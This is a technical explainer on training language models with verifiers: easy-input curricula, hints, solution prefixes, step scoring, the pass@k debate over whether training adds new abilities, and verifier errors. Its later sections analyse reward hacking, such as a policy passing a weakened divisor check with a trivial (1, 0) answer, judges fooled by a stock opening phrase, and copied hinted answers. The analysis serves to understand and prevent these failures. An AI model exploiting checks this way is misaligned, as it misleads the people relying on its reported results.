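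### Easier inputs

The remedy that worked on the star graphs was to mix easier graphs into the training data in equal proportions. Prakash and Buvanesh still trained with Dr. GRPO, as before.

| Graphs added to the hard ones | Did the model learn the hard graphs? |
|---|---|
| Five branches of five nodes | yes |
| Two branches of five nodes | no |
| Five branches of two nodes | no |
| All three kinds | yes |

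The model's written reasoning suggests why two of the mixtures failed. With two-branch graphs, it often learned to explore two branches and then answer, which doesn't work when there are ten. With two-node branches, it could find the answer by looking up one link, so it never learned to follow a branch to its end and go back. In both cases the average reward levelled off near 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the data and none of the hard half.

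One of the provers was trained only on the graphs with five branches of five nodes, yet it solved about 65% of the hard graphs. This is further evidence that the right kind of easy input teaches a skill that carries over to harder input. A model like that could start the loop on the hard graphs without any demonstrations.

It is hard to predict which easy inputs will help, so Prakash and Buvanesh advise adding inputs of every available difficulty. Their evidence comes from one artificial task and one small model, and they leave open whether the advice holds for mathematics or programming.

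Easy pairs for the divisor task can have the same weakness as the short branches. Training on a pair such as (212, 106), where the answer is one of the inputs, does little to help the model handle (212, 159). Pairs that take two or three divisions are more likely to be useful. Easier inputs work only if the policy sometimes succeeds on them, so no easy pair would help an untrained network, which almost never writes a valid answer even for (1, 1).

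Adding easy mathematics problems to the training set can reduce how much a model improves on hard ones. Qu and colleagues trained on 256 hard problems and then added problems that the model already solved about 30% of the time. Adding 256 of these easier problems lowered the success rate on the hard problems after training from 13.6% to 8.2%, and adding 1,000 lowered it to 2.2%. They attribute this to *ray interference*, in which a policy improves first where it already earns rewards, and those updates slow its progress elsewhere.

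In one test, adding an unrelated easy problem to training on a single hard problem considerably slowed learning on the hard one. A closely related easy problem slowed it much less, if at all. The paper's text describes a slight speed-up, but a figure caption describes slower learning than with the hard problem alone.

Two differences could explain why the results disagree. Training on hard inputs alone achieved nothing on the graphs, so easy inputs had no progress to disrupt, whereas Qu and colleagues' model made progress on the hard problems without help. The same procedure also solves every star graph, while a hard mathematics problem may need an idea that no easy problem uses. A designer should therefore add easy inputs when a run has stalled completely, choose ones that use the same skills as the hard inputs, and consider removing them once outputs for the hard inputs start to pass the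 verifier.

Two earlier examples of the approach come from formal mathematics. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022) applied expert iteration to theorem statements of varied difficulty, given without proofs, and found that the model gradually learned to prove harder ones. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that Hubert and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, generates many variants of a hard problem itself and trains on those it can prove before returning to the original.

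### Showing the policy the answer

If the training data include final answers but no solutions, the answer can serve as a hint. For questions the model gets wrong, STaR (2022) adds the correct answer to the prompt, and the model tries to produce reasoning that leads to it. If the reasoning ends in that answer, the model trains on the question and the reasoning with the hint removed.

Knowing the answer can make a solution easier to find, as in long division. A hint raises the acceptance rate more when it helps with the hard part of the task. For (212, 159), a hint could give the divisor, 53, but the trained divisor networks already found the divisor almost every time and failed on the coefficients. Telling them the first coefficient would help more.

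The hint can also weaken the check. If the hint contains the final answer and the verifier checks only that answer, a match is not evidence of valid reasoning. Suppose that, in 100 attempts with a hint, the policy finds valid reasoning 5 times, and another 60 times writes an irrelevant argument and copies the answer. All 65 outputs pass, and more than nine in ten of them teach the policy to justify an answer it already has. Hints are safest when the verifier checks something they do not give away. The divisor verifier avoids this problem because it also checks the coefficients.

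### Starting partway through a correct solution

A demonstration too difficult to imitate may still be a good starting point. Zhang et al. and Qu et al. both give the policy the beginning of a correct solution, called a prefix, and let it write the rest. The verifier checks the result, and the policy trains only on the tokens it wrote.

The methods differ in how they choose the prefix. BREAD first samples eight outputs without a prefix. If all of them fail, it divides the demonstration into ten parts and tries the first half as a prefix. It lengthens the prefix if every output still fails and shortens it if every output passes. The search ends when some outputs pass and others fail. As the policy improves, it needs fewer and shorter prefixes.

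POPE chooses the prefix once, before training, by trying several lengths and taking the shortest that lets the starting model succeed at least once. Half the training prompts then include the prefix.

In the ten-step example, the length of the prefix makes a large difference to what eight samples can find.

| Correct steps given | Acceptance rate | Chance of at least one success in eight samples |
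|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000006 | 0.005% |
| 5 | 0.0024 | 1.9% |
| 7 | 0.027 | 20% |
| 9 | 0.3 | 94% |

Starting near the end also lets the policy learn the task backwards. Given nine of the ten steps, it succeeds 30% of the time. Once it has mastered the last step, it can start after eight steps, and its chance of success is again about 30% because only one of the two remaining steps is new. If the policy retains what it learned, it never has to get ten unfamiliar steps right at once.

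Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this for a random walk. The student must get from position 0 to position K by moving one place left or right at a time, and at first it chooses each move by coin toss. The expert jumps several places at a time, which the student cannot copy, so fine-tuning on the expert's path has no effect. With K = 1,000 and a limit of 25,000 moves, the student reaches the goal in about one attempt in four billion.

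Suppose the expert reaches the goal in 200 jumps of five places. The student can start at the expert's last stop before the goal, memorise the first route that works, and then start one stop earlier. If the student is allowed up to ten attempts at each of the 200 stages, or 2,000 in total, the theorem guarantees at least a 99% chance that it completes them all. The student only memorises one route, so the theorem does not show whether it could handle a new input.

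On MATH, BREAD scored about the same as GRPO after a full warm start. On NuminaMath-CoT, it scored 11 to 12 points higher for both model sizes, and in the case where Zhang and colleagues counted, it used demonstrations for only 37% of the questions. They also trained on 500 questions chosen because a fine-tuned model had failed all three attempts at each. BREAD improved steadily on held-out questions from this set, while the other methods improved little or not at all. Three failures are a weak test of difficulty, though, because a model that solves a question 20% of the time fails three attempts in a row about half the time.

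Qu and colleagues used the stricter test of 128 failures. The table gives success rates on the hard training problems after training, for a single attempt and for the best of 16, with no prefix in any prompt.

| Training problems | GRPO alone | GRPO with prefixes (POPE) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 hard | 13.6% / 32.9% | 15.5% / 42.5% |
| 256 hard and 256 easy | 8.2% / 23.8% | 14.3% / 38.9% |
| 256 hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% / 25.1% | 14.0% / 36.4% |

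Prefixes helped most when the training data also contained many easy problems. Without the easy problems, prefixes raised single-attempt accuracy by only 2 points. Adding prefixes to the largest mixture barely changed the AIME score (62.0% compared with 61.9%) but raised the score on HMMT, a harder competition, from 37.0% to 40.5%. Neither competition was in the training data.

These runs had not completely stalled. The starting model's success rate on the hard problems was 0.57%, and at that rate a problem has almost an even chance of going unsolved in 128 attempts. GRPO alone raised the rate to 13.6%. The experiment therefore shows that prefixes speed up a slow run and protect it from interference, but it does not test a policy with no successes.

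Practice with a prefix helps the policy solve problems without one, even though it never trains on the prefix itself. Qu and colleagues suggest this happens because reasoning models often go back over earlier steps, so the policy restates and reworks parts of the prefix in its own words. To test this, they told the model to continue without repeating or referring to the prefix, and it solved more problems with a prefix but fewer without one.

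Training on the whole solution worked less well. Qu and colleagues gave the starting model the same prefixes, kept its successful completions, and fine-tuned it on prefix and completion together. Like STaR, this trains the model to produce without help what it first produced with help. The success rate on the hard problems was 5.1%, compared with 13.6% for GRPO alone.

Both methods need a correct solution for each hard input, which a designer may not have. They also fail if the policy cannot follow the solution it is given. Zhang and colleagues mention the extreme case of a small model that cannot reach the answer even after reading the expert's full solution, and suggest asking the expert for simpler solutions.

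### Checking each step

A verifier that checks unfinished outputs can help without any demonstrations. In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) study a verifier that decides whether a prefix can still lead to a valid output. They show that access to such a verifier can make an intractable problem tractable, even in very simple settings.

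The simplest way to use a verifier that can check prefixes is *tokenwise rejection sampling*, which resamples each token until the verifier accepts the prefix ending in that token. The finished outputs can then go into the training set like any others.

An exact verifier of this kind can be as hard to build as a solver. A program that could always determine whether a prefix leads to a valid output could write the output itself, by trying every next token and keeping one that passes. For a nine-token divisor answer with about 210 possible tokens, it would need at most 1,890 checks. So if a task is hard to solve, no fast program can check its prefixes without error. In the divisor task, the number 1 divides both 212 and 159, but no coefficients can complete an answer that starts with 1, and a program has to compute the greatest common divisor to detect this.

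An imperfect step check can still be enough. Suppose it accepts every correct step but also 10% of wrong ones. In the ten-step example, an accepted step is then correct with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.07), or 81%, and all ten are correct 12% of the time. A reliable verifier of finished outputs can discard the rest. One fully correct output takes about 220 single steps on average, compared with 33 with a perfect step check and 1.7 million with none.

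Most of the failures in this calculation happen because the policy keeps building on a wrong step. Botta and colleagues tested a sampler that can *backtrack*, erasing the last few tokens and trying again. In their experiments, it was more accurate, produced more varied outputs and used less computation than simpler kinds of rejection sampling.

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses step scores to train the policy instead of to guide sampling. The scores come from a *process reward model*, a neural network trained to judge steps of reasoning. If at least one output in a group is correct, training follows ordinary GRPO without the scores. If every output fails, each step gets the sum of its own score and those of all later steps, and training favours steps whose sum is above the group's average. The policy can then learn from groups that would otherwise produce no update.

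Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced no correct output for 42% of MATH problems and 79% of problems in the harder DAPO-MATH set. After one pass of GRPO, these shares had fallen only to 39% and 78%. Agrawal and colleagues report that VeriGate improved average accuracy on six benchmarks by about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter model.

In the VeriGate paper's own analysis, the process reward model's scores separated right from wrong solutions fairly well on easy problems, but on DAPO-MATH the model gave many correct solutions low scores. This is a concern because VeriGate relies on the scores only when every output has failed, which happens mostly on hard problems, where the scores are least accurate.

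Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to all the summed scores, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change the update. This blocks one way for a policy to raise its scores without better reasoning, but the policy can still raise them by adding steps. If every step scores 0.5, the first step has a sum of 4 in an eight-step output and 2 in a four-step output, so training favours the first step of the longer output even though neither output is better.

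VeriGate has also not been shown to start a run without any initial successes. In its main experiments, the starting models already solved more than half of the MATH problems at least once, so the policy was also learning from ordinary successes. On the star graphs, where the policy had no successes to learn from, step scores from much stronger provers were not enough to start the run.

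## Can training on accepted outputs reach problems the first policy could not solve?

A verifier can only accept outputs that the policy has already written, so filtering alone cannot add a solution that the starting policy never produces. Some researchers think many rounds of training mainly raise the frequency of solutions that the starting model already found occasionally. Others think long training on varied tasks leads to solutions that the starting model would not have found in any realistic number of attempts. Both groups rely mainly on comparing pass@k before and after training. Most of their evidence comes from GRPO and related methods, which also learn from failures, rather than from filtered fine-tuning alone.

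### How accuracy can rise while pass@256 falls

Suppose half the inputs in a test are easy and half are hard. Before training, the policy solves easy inputs in 20% of its attempts and hard ones in 2%. Training raises the success rate on easy inputs to 80% and lowers the rate on hard ones to 0.02%.

| Attempts per input, k | Pass@k before training | Pass@k after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 40% |
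| 8 | 49% | 50% |
| 64 | 86% | 51% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 52% |

Average accuracy (pass@1) almost quadruples. But with nine or more attempts, the untrained policy does better, because it still solves the hard inputs given enough tries.

### The evidence that training mostly sharpens

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared four starting models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and LLaMA-3.1-8B) with versions trained with GRPO on school and competition mathematics. On six benchmarks, they drew between 128 and 1,024 samples per problem. The trained models led at k = 1, but the starting models overtook them on every benchmark as k grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32B starting model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Tests on programming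 and image problems gave similar curves.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and followed both measures during the run.

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
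| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On new problems, the first 150 steps raised accuracy by 15 points and lowered pass@256 by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised accuracy by only 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4, so much of the narrowing came after most of the accuracy gain.

Lists of solved problems show the same thing. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, the 7B starting model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of which the starting model had also solved. On about 50 programming problems, a trained model failed to solve four that its starting model had solved, and solved one that its starting model had not.

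### ProRL and the evidence for new solutions

Liu and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *ProRL*, short for prolonged reinforcement learning. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with GRPO for much longer than usual, periodically replacing the reference model in the drift penalty so that the penalty did not tie the policy to its starting point. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), Liu and colleagues report a lasting expansion in what the model could solve on some hard programming tasks and on tasks unlike its earlier training, and plateaus on others.

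Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, retested the ProRL models with far more samples, up to 8,192 per problem in mathematics and 16,384 on some puzzles. Four of them had also worked on ProRL. They sorted 3,404 questions by which model ever solved them:

| Who solved the question at least once? | Mathematics | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 1,349 | 1,039 |
| Only the trained model (ProRL, version 2) | 9 | 39 |
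| Only the starting model | 62 | 113 |
| Neither | 127 | 666 |

The trained model solved 48 questions that the first policy did not, and failed 175 that the first policy had solved. Some of these differences are due to chance, since a model that solves a question once in 5,000 attempts may or may not solve it in a given test. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses.

Results varied widely between tasks, which the totals don't show. On one set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, the trained model solved 96% at the first attempt and the starting model 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, an earlier version of ProRL solved more than the starting model at every number of attempts that Wu and colleagues tried. On a task about counting animals' legs, it solved 28% at the first attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model, but after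 1,024 attempts it had solved 30% and the starting model 40%.

Model size seems to matter too. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), the 7B starting model caught up with its trained version on AIME problems, but the 32B starting model never did. On Zebra Puzzle, a logic task that is probably rarer in the models' pretraining data, both trained models solved problems that their starting models could not.

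### Are the crossings real?

Pass@k curves can cross by chance, especially on a benchmark with only 30 problems. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, developed a test that counts a crossing only if the data support both that the trained model beats the base model at some small k and that it trails the base model at a larger one. Of nine published models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, only one passed, and only narrowly. None passed after correcting for the number of tests.

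Those evaluations also cut off long answers. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one starting model hit the limit in 31% of its attempts and a trained version of it in 12%. Unfinished answers count as wrong, so a tight limit can hide the starting model's ability. Yang therefore raised the limit to about 32,000 tokens and used 1,060 competition problems from outside the training data. Two 1.5B models, one of them ProRL, now fell behind their starting model at between 11 and 63 attempts. Two 7B models showed no reliable loss in up to 128 attempts.

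The clearest result comes from Yang's own training runs, which all started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. On 3,000 new problems, all four GRPO runs fell behind the starting model at around 200 attempts per problem and were still behind at 4,096. A supervised fine-tuning run stayed ahead throughout. Narrowing therefore does occur in small models, but not every kind of training causes it and not every larger model shows it.

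### What pass@k cannot show

A checker that compares only final answers also accepts lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that made 1,024 random guesses at a problem would have about a 64% chance of getting it right at least once. A random guess is much less likely to pass the divisor verifier, because it would have to include valid coefficients.

To check whether models were guessing, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to GSM8K questions that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The starting model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, they checked only six or seven questions per model, and one or two for each model had no valid solution. Guessing therefore does not explain the GSM8K results, but it may matter more on harder problems. It is less of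 a concern for the programming results, since random code rarely passes a set of tests.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) changes the measure, counting a right answer only if another language model also judges the reasoning to be correct. The paper reports that the 32B starting model often reached right answers through flawed reasoning, which inflated its ordinary pass@k. The stricter measure corrects for that inflation but introduces errors of its own, because the judging model makes mistakes.

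*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes counting the problems that a model solves in at least a given share of its attempts. In the invented example above, no input reaches a 50% threshold before training, and half do afterwards. This measure suits someone who needs reliable answers, but it is less useful for judging whether the loop can continue, since even one accepted output in 1,000 attempts gives the next round something to train on.

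A model tested twice, with no training in between, would appear to gain and lose problems. If it solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average, it has about a 63% chance of solving it at least once in a test of 256 attempts. The chance that it fails a first test and passes a second is about 23%. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that a model trained with GRPO lost 6.3% of the problems its starting model could solve and newly solved 5.4%. Without a repeated test of the starting model, we cannot tell how much of this change came from training.

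### How rare solutions disappear

Suppose the policy solves an input in 40% of its attempts, 39% with a common solution and 1% with a rare one. If each round draws 64 samples, the rare solution will be missing from about 53% of rounds (0.99⁶⁴), and every accepted output in those rounds will use the common solution. A policy that copied those outputs exactly would never write the rare solution again, so no later round could restore it.

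The verifier accepts both solutions equally. The rare one starts as 2.5% of the accepted outputs, and its average share across many runs remains 2.5%. In any single run, however, its share changes by chance, and once it reaches zero it stays there. With exact copying and enough rounds, about 97.5% of runs would end with only the common solution and 2.5% with only the rare one. Biologists call the same process genetic drift.

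A neural network does not copy its training outputs exactly, so a solution that was not sampled becomes rarer but not impossible. If its probability fell from 1% to 0.01%, the chance of seeing it at least once in the next 64 samples would fall from 47% to 0.6%. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) describes this as a compounding penalty.

Losing one solution does not lower pass@k on an input that the policy can still solve another way. For (212, 159), any valid proof is enough. The loss is harmful when the rare solution uses a method that other inputs require.

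Yang also found a different kind of loss, in which training made the model fail on problems it could previously solve. The starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL training, the model solved one of them in 105 attempts and the other in none. Hard problems became easier on average, and the deficit at large k came from the 2% to 3% of previously solved problems on which the trained model had converged on a single wrong answer. It usually still gave that answer when Yang had it continue from up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution. Training probably reinforced approaches that work on most problems at the expense of the correct approach to these few.

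### F-GRPO: smaller updates on easy inputs

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculated how often GRPO updates the policy without having seen a rare solution. GRPO changes nothing when all outputs in a group pass or all fail. For N samples, an acceptance rate p and a rare solution with probability r, the chance of an update that misses the rare solution is

(1 − r)ᴺ − (p − r)ᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ.

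The first term is the chance that the rare solution is absent. The other two terms remove the groups whose outputs are all accepted or all rejected. The second column of the table applies the formula to the example with p = 0.4 and r = 0.01. The last two columns give average results for Qwen2.5-7B on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Chance of an update that misses the rare solution | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
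|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| GRPO, N = 2 | 47% | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| GRPO, N = 4 | 81% | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| GRPO, N = 8 | 91% | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO, N = 16 | 85% | 38.4% | 67.5% |
| GRPO, N = 32 | 72% | 39.2% | 70.1% |
| F-GRPO, N = 8 | 91% | 38.6% | 70.3% |

With two samples per group, about half the groups are all accepted or all rejected, so they don't change the policy. Larger groups are more likely to include the rare solution, but the chance is still only about 28% with 32 samples. Medium-sized groups cause the most damage in both the formula and the experiment. Both columns change direction at exactly N = 8, but this is partly a coincidence, because other values of p and r would move the peak.

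F-GRPO multiplies each group's update by (1 − a)^γ, where a is the share of the group that passed and γ is usually 0.5. If seven of eight outputs pass, the update shrinks to 35% of its normal size. If only one passes, it shrinks to 94%. The policy changes less on inputs it already solves most of the time. The method cannot reinforce a solution that the policy did not sample, but it slows the loss of such solutions.

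With eight samples per problem, F-GRPO raised pass@256 from 64.1% to 70.3%, about what ordinary GRPO achieved with four times as many samples. Pass@256 also rose in all nine combinations of model and algorithm that Plyusov and colleagues tried, by 3.9 points on average in mathematics. But much of the gain seems to come from smaller updates in general, since pass@256 reached 69.2% when they just lowered GRPO's learning rate to match.

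F-GRPO only brought pass@256 back to the 70.5% the model had before training. Another algorithm, CISPO, reached 73.2%, and 76.8% with the new weighting. So pass@256 does not have to fall when accuracy rises, at least in mathematics, the area of training. On three benchmarks outside mathematics, the same model averaged 65.9%, compared with 70.7% before training.

### How can the loop go beyond its starting point?

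Training on accepted outputs for one input also changes what the policy writes for others. In the earlier ten-step example, raising success per step from 30% to 60% cut the average number of attempts per accepted output from 169,000 to 165. If training on other inputs produces that improvement, a later round can sample and train on a full solution that the first round had almost no chance of finding.

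In this example, both sides of the dispute are right. Training only made the policy more reliable at steps it could already perform, but it can now solve a problem that it previously could not solve in practice.

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on only single operations from invented algebra systems, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. Of the test problems that a starting model had failed 128 times in a row, the trained models solved 22.6% in at least one attempt in eight, with an average success rate of 60% on those they solved.

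Whether those problems were beyond the starting models depends on how many attempts the models are allowed. In the paper's example, a problem with five steps, each with a 30% chance of success, is solved 0.24% of the time. All of 128 attempts would fail 73% of the time, but 1,024 attempts would include at least one success 92% of the time. A researcher who stopped at 128 attempts would probably report that training had produced a new ability, while one who continued to 1,024 would probably report that the starting model catches up when given enough attempts.

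Training on single steps does not always work so well. The models in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) gained 10 points on unfamiliar combinations of skills after reinforcement learning on the skills separately, and 38 points after practising combinations. Practice on combinations of three steps carried over to unseen combinations of up to eight. In *OMEGA* (2025), a 7B model learned separate mathematical skills well but often failed when a problem required combining two of them.

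Problems that need a new idea remain the hardest. *OMEGA* found accuracy near zero on most problems that called for an unfamiliar strategy. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model trained to write programs that simulate bouncing objects passed all the tests on 60% to 70% of problems that combined familiar features in new ways, but on almost none that involved a new type of motion. So far, there is much better evidence that training helps models recombine and extend known skills than that it helps them invent new ones.

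Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, offer a reason why expansion appears mostly on unfamiliar tasks. In their experiments, training on a mixture of problems mainly improved performance on the easy ones. Training on hard problems did more to expand the range of problems the model could solve, but too much of it made the model forget how to solve easy ones. On an unfamiliar task, the model has little to forget, so the gains show up in pass@k. In mathematics, where the starting model already solves many problems, forgetting can hide these gains.

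Outside help can more directly widen the range of problems a model can solve. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, alternated GRPO with fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems at the edge of the model's ability. Over three rounds, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points across five models, while GRPO alone lowered it by 0.5. Those gains do not show which problems a policy can learn to solve from its own outputs, because the teacher supplied solutions the policy had not found.

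### What evidence would show this?

A convincing experiment would begin with problems that the starting policy has failed about 10,000 times each, so its success rate on each is below roughly 0.03%. A second batch of samples from the same policy would show how many of these problems it solves by luck. The researchers would then train the model on the hard problems and others, without outside solutions, and record when each hard problem first produced an accepted output. A comparison run would use the same number of samples on the hard problems alone. If only the run with other problems began to solve the hard ones, generalisation would be the likely cause.

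The divisor task would allow a more precise test because researchers can compute p(x) instead of estimating it from samples. A program can list every valid proof for a pair of numbers up to a length limit, and the policy's probabilities for those proofs add up to p(x), even when it is as low as one in a billion. Researchers could train only on pairs that Euclid's algorithm finishes in three divisions or fewer, and track p(x) on pairs that take six or more. If p(x) on the harder pairs rose from one in a billion to one in a thousand, the gain could only have come from what the policy learned on the easier pairs, and the next round of sampling could start finding valid proofs for the harder ones.

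## What does the model learn when the verifier accepts wrong outputs?

The divisor verifier checks that d is positive, that it divides both inputs and that the equation holds. Suppose a programmer leaves out the division test. For (212, 159), the verifier accepts 106 with (2, −2) because 424 − 318 = 106, even though 106 does not divide 159. The output goes into the training set, and fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce it.

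An even easier way to pass is to answer with the first number and the coefficients (1, 0). The first input times 1 plus the second times 0 always equals the first input, so 212 with (1, 0) satisfies the equation, and a policy that always answers this way has an acceptance rate of 100%. If we draw both numbers uniformly from 1 to 10,000, its answer is correct for only about one pair in 1,000. The soundness error of this verifier is 1, so a high acceptance rate no longer guarantees anything about correctness.

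### How many accepted outputs are wrong?

Let c be the probability that an output is correct, and let f be the *false acceptance rate*, the probability that the verifier accepts an output that is wrong. Assume that the verifier accepts every correct output. Out of all outputs, a share c is then correct and accepted, and a share f(1 − c) is wrong and accepted. The share of wrong outputs among the accepted ones is

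w = f(1 − c) / (c + f(1 − c)).

If the verifier also rejects a fraction r of the correct outputs, the c in the denominator becomes (1 − r)c, and w rises. The table uses f = 2% and r = 0.

| Correct outputs, c | Correct and accepted, per 1,000 samples | Wrong and accepted, per 1,000 samples | Wrong share of accepted outputs, w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| 10% | 100 | 18 | 15% |
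| 1% | 10 | 20 | 66% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 20 | 95% |

When the starting policy is weak, the verifier therefore accepts few of its outputs, and most of those are wrong. False acceptances can also hide a lack of progress. A policy that is never correct still gets 2% of its outputs accepted, so a designer who only counts acceptances would think it had started producing correct outputs.

The same formula applies to each input separately. In the earlier example with 100 easy pairs and 900 hard ones, a 2% false acceptance rate would make 3% of accepted outputs wrong on the easy pairs, 66% on the hard ones, and 28% overall. Keeping one accepted output per pair would raise the overall share to 45%, because it gives hard pairs more weight. Methods that give more weight to hard inputs therefore need a more reliable verifier.

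Real verifiers often have error rates much higher than 2%. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) compared several verifiers' verdicts with the true answers. The figures are for outputs from Qwen3-4B before any reinforcement learning.

| Problems | Verifier | Wrong outputs that it accepts, f | Accepted outputs that are wrong, w |
|---|---|---|---|
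| CodeContests (programming) | public test cases | 9% | 21% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | public test cases | 11% | 24% |
| TACO (programming) | public test cases | 12% | 65% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | format and simple constraints | 65% | 73% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | the model looks for its own errors | 88% | 46% |

The tests for CodeContests and TACO accept similar fractions of wrong programs, but the share of accepted programs that are wrong is three times as high on TACO. According to the formula, this is because the model was right in about 25% of its attempts on CodeContests but only about 6% on TACO. Xu and colleagues separately measured the model's single-attempt accuracy on CodeContests and also got 25%.

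### Why honest demonstrations are less exposed

The extended Euclidean algorithm returns 53 with (1, −1) whether or not the verifier checks for divisibility. Its demonstrations therefore stay correct even if that check is missing, no matter how weak the policy is.

Even an imperfect source produces a training set with far fewer wrong solutions than a weak policy does. If people solve 80% of the problems correctly and the verifier accepts 2% of wrong solutions (f = 2%), only 0.5% of the accepted solutions are wrong. With the same verifier and a policy that is right 1% of the time, two-thirds of the accepted solutions are wrong.

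This is another reason to begin with a warm start. If the warm start raises the policy's correct rate from 1% to 50%, the wrong share of the first round's accepted outputs falls from 66% to 2%. But demonstrations protect only the training done on them, so once the loop begins, the policy can still produce wrong outputs that pass because of the missing check.

### Do later rounds make the problem worse?

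What the model learns depends on whether the verifier errs at random or always accepts the same wrong outputs. Suppose a policy is right 1% of the time, the verifier accepts a fraction f = 2% of wrong outputs, and each round of training fits the policy exactly to the accepted outputs.

If the verifier accepts every correct output and 2% of wrong ones, with its errors random and independent, each round multiplies the odds of a correct output by 50. The correct rate rises from 1% to 34%, then to 96% and 99.9%.

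A missing check produces a different kind of error, because the verifier accepts 106 with (2, −2) every time. After one round of exact fitting, the policy produces only outputs that pass, of which 34% are correct and 66% are wrong. The next round therefore filters out nothing, and the errors stay. The false acceptance rate also rises from 2% to 100%, because the verifier accepts every wrong output the policy still produces.

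Gradient updates can increase the wrong share further. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse a small example with one input and three possible outputs: a correct one, a wrong one that the verifier accepts, and one that it rejects. Each output has its own adjustable score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. When training increases the acceptance rate in very small gradient steps, the accepted output that starts with the higher probability gains probability faster. Solving their equations for two of the starting points in the first table gives the results below.

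| Acceptance rate during training | Weak start: correct | Weak start: w | Strong start: correct | Strong start: w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start (3% and 51%) | 1% | 66% | 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 5% | 94% | 89% | 0.7% |
| 99% | 2% | 98% | 99% | 0.2% |

From the weak start, the correct rate rises to a peak of about 7.5%, when a little over 60% of the outputs pass, and then falls as the wrong output displaces correct ones. From the strong start, the same updates nearly eliminate the wrong output. Moya and colleagues caution that this result comes from how the example sets its probabilities and that not every neural network will behave this way.

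In a network with shared parameters, a wrong output that is rare at first can also spread if it follows a simple pattern. Copying the first number and giving (1, 0) as the coefficients passes the verifier for every pair, while valid coefficients have to be worked out each time. Language-model judges can have similar weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites tests in which such judges accepted 35% to 67% of wrong answers that began with "Let's solve this problem step by step". A policy that learns to open with that sentence has a better chance of acceptance on every problem.

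### When does the wrong share grow?

Moya and colleagues derive a condition for any policy trained with exact gradients. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the gradients of the log probabilities of three groups of outputs: correct, wrong but accepted, and rejected. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct output. The wrong share w then grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + w · ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

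The second term is never negative. It reflects how accepted wrong outputs pull the update towards themselves, more strongly when there are more of them. The first term can have either sign. It is positive when the changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also favour accepted wrong outputs over correct ones. With the weakened divisor verifier, training favours any output that satisfies the equation, and the (1, 0) recipe satisfies it with the least arithmetic, so the first term could well be positive.

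The policy does not always become less accurate when a larger share of its accepted outputs is wrong. If the verifier accepts a fraction p of outputs and a fraction w of those are wrong, the correct rate is p(1 − w), which can rise even as w grows if p rises fast enough. For example, at p = 60% and w = 30%, a one-point rise in p adds 0.7 points of correct outputs if w stays fixed. The correct rate falls if w also rises by more than about 1.15 points.

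Moya and colleagues observed both outcomes in a small simulated choice problem. When 10% of accepted outputs were wrong at the start, correctness and acceptance rose throughout the run. At 30%, correctness rose at first and then fell, while acceptance kept rising. At 50%, correctness fell from the start.

### Can the training record reveal the errors?

Moya and colleagues prove that no method can be guaranteed to detect false acceptances in the training logs if it uses only the inputs, outputs, verdicts and quantities computed from them.

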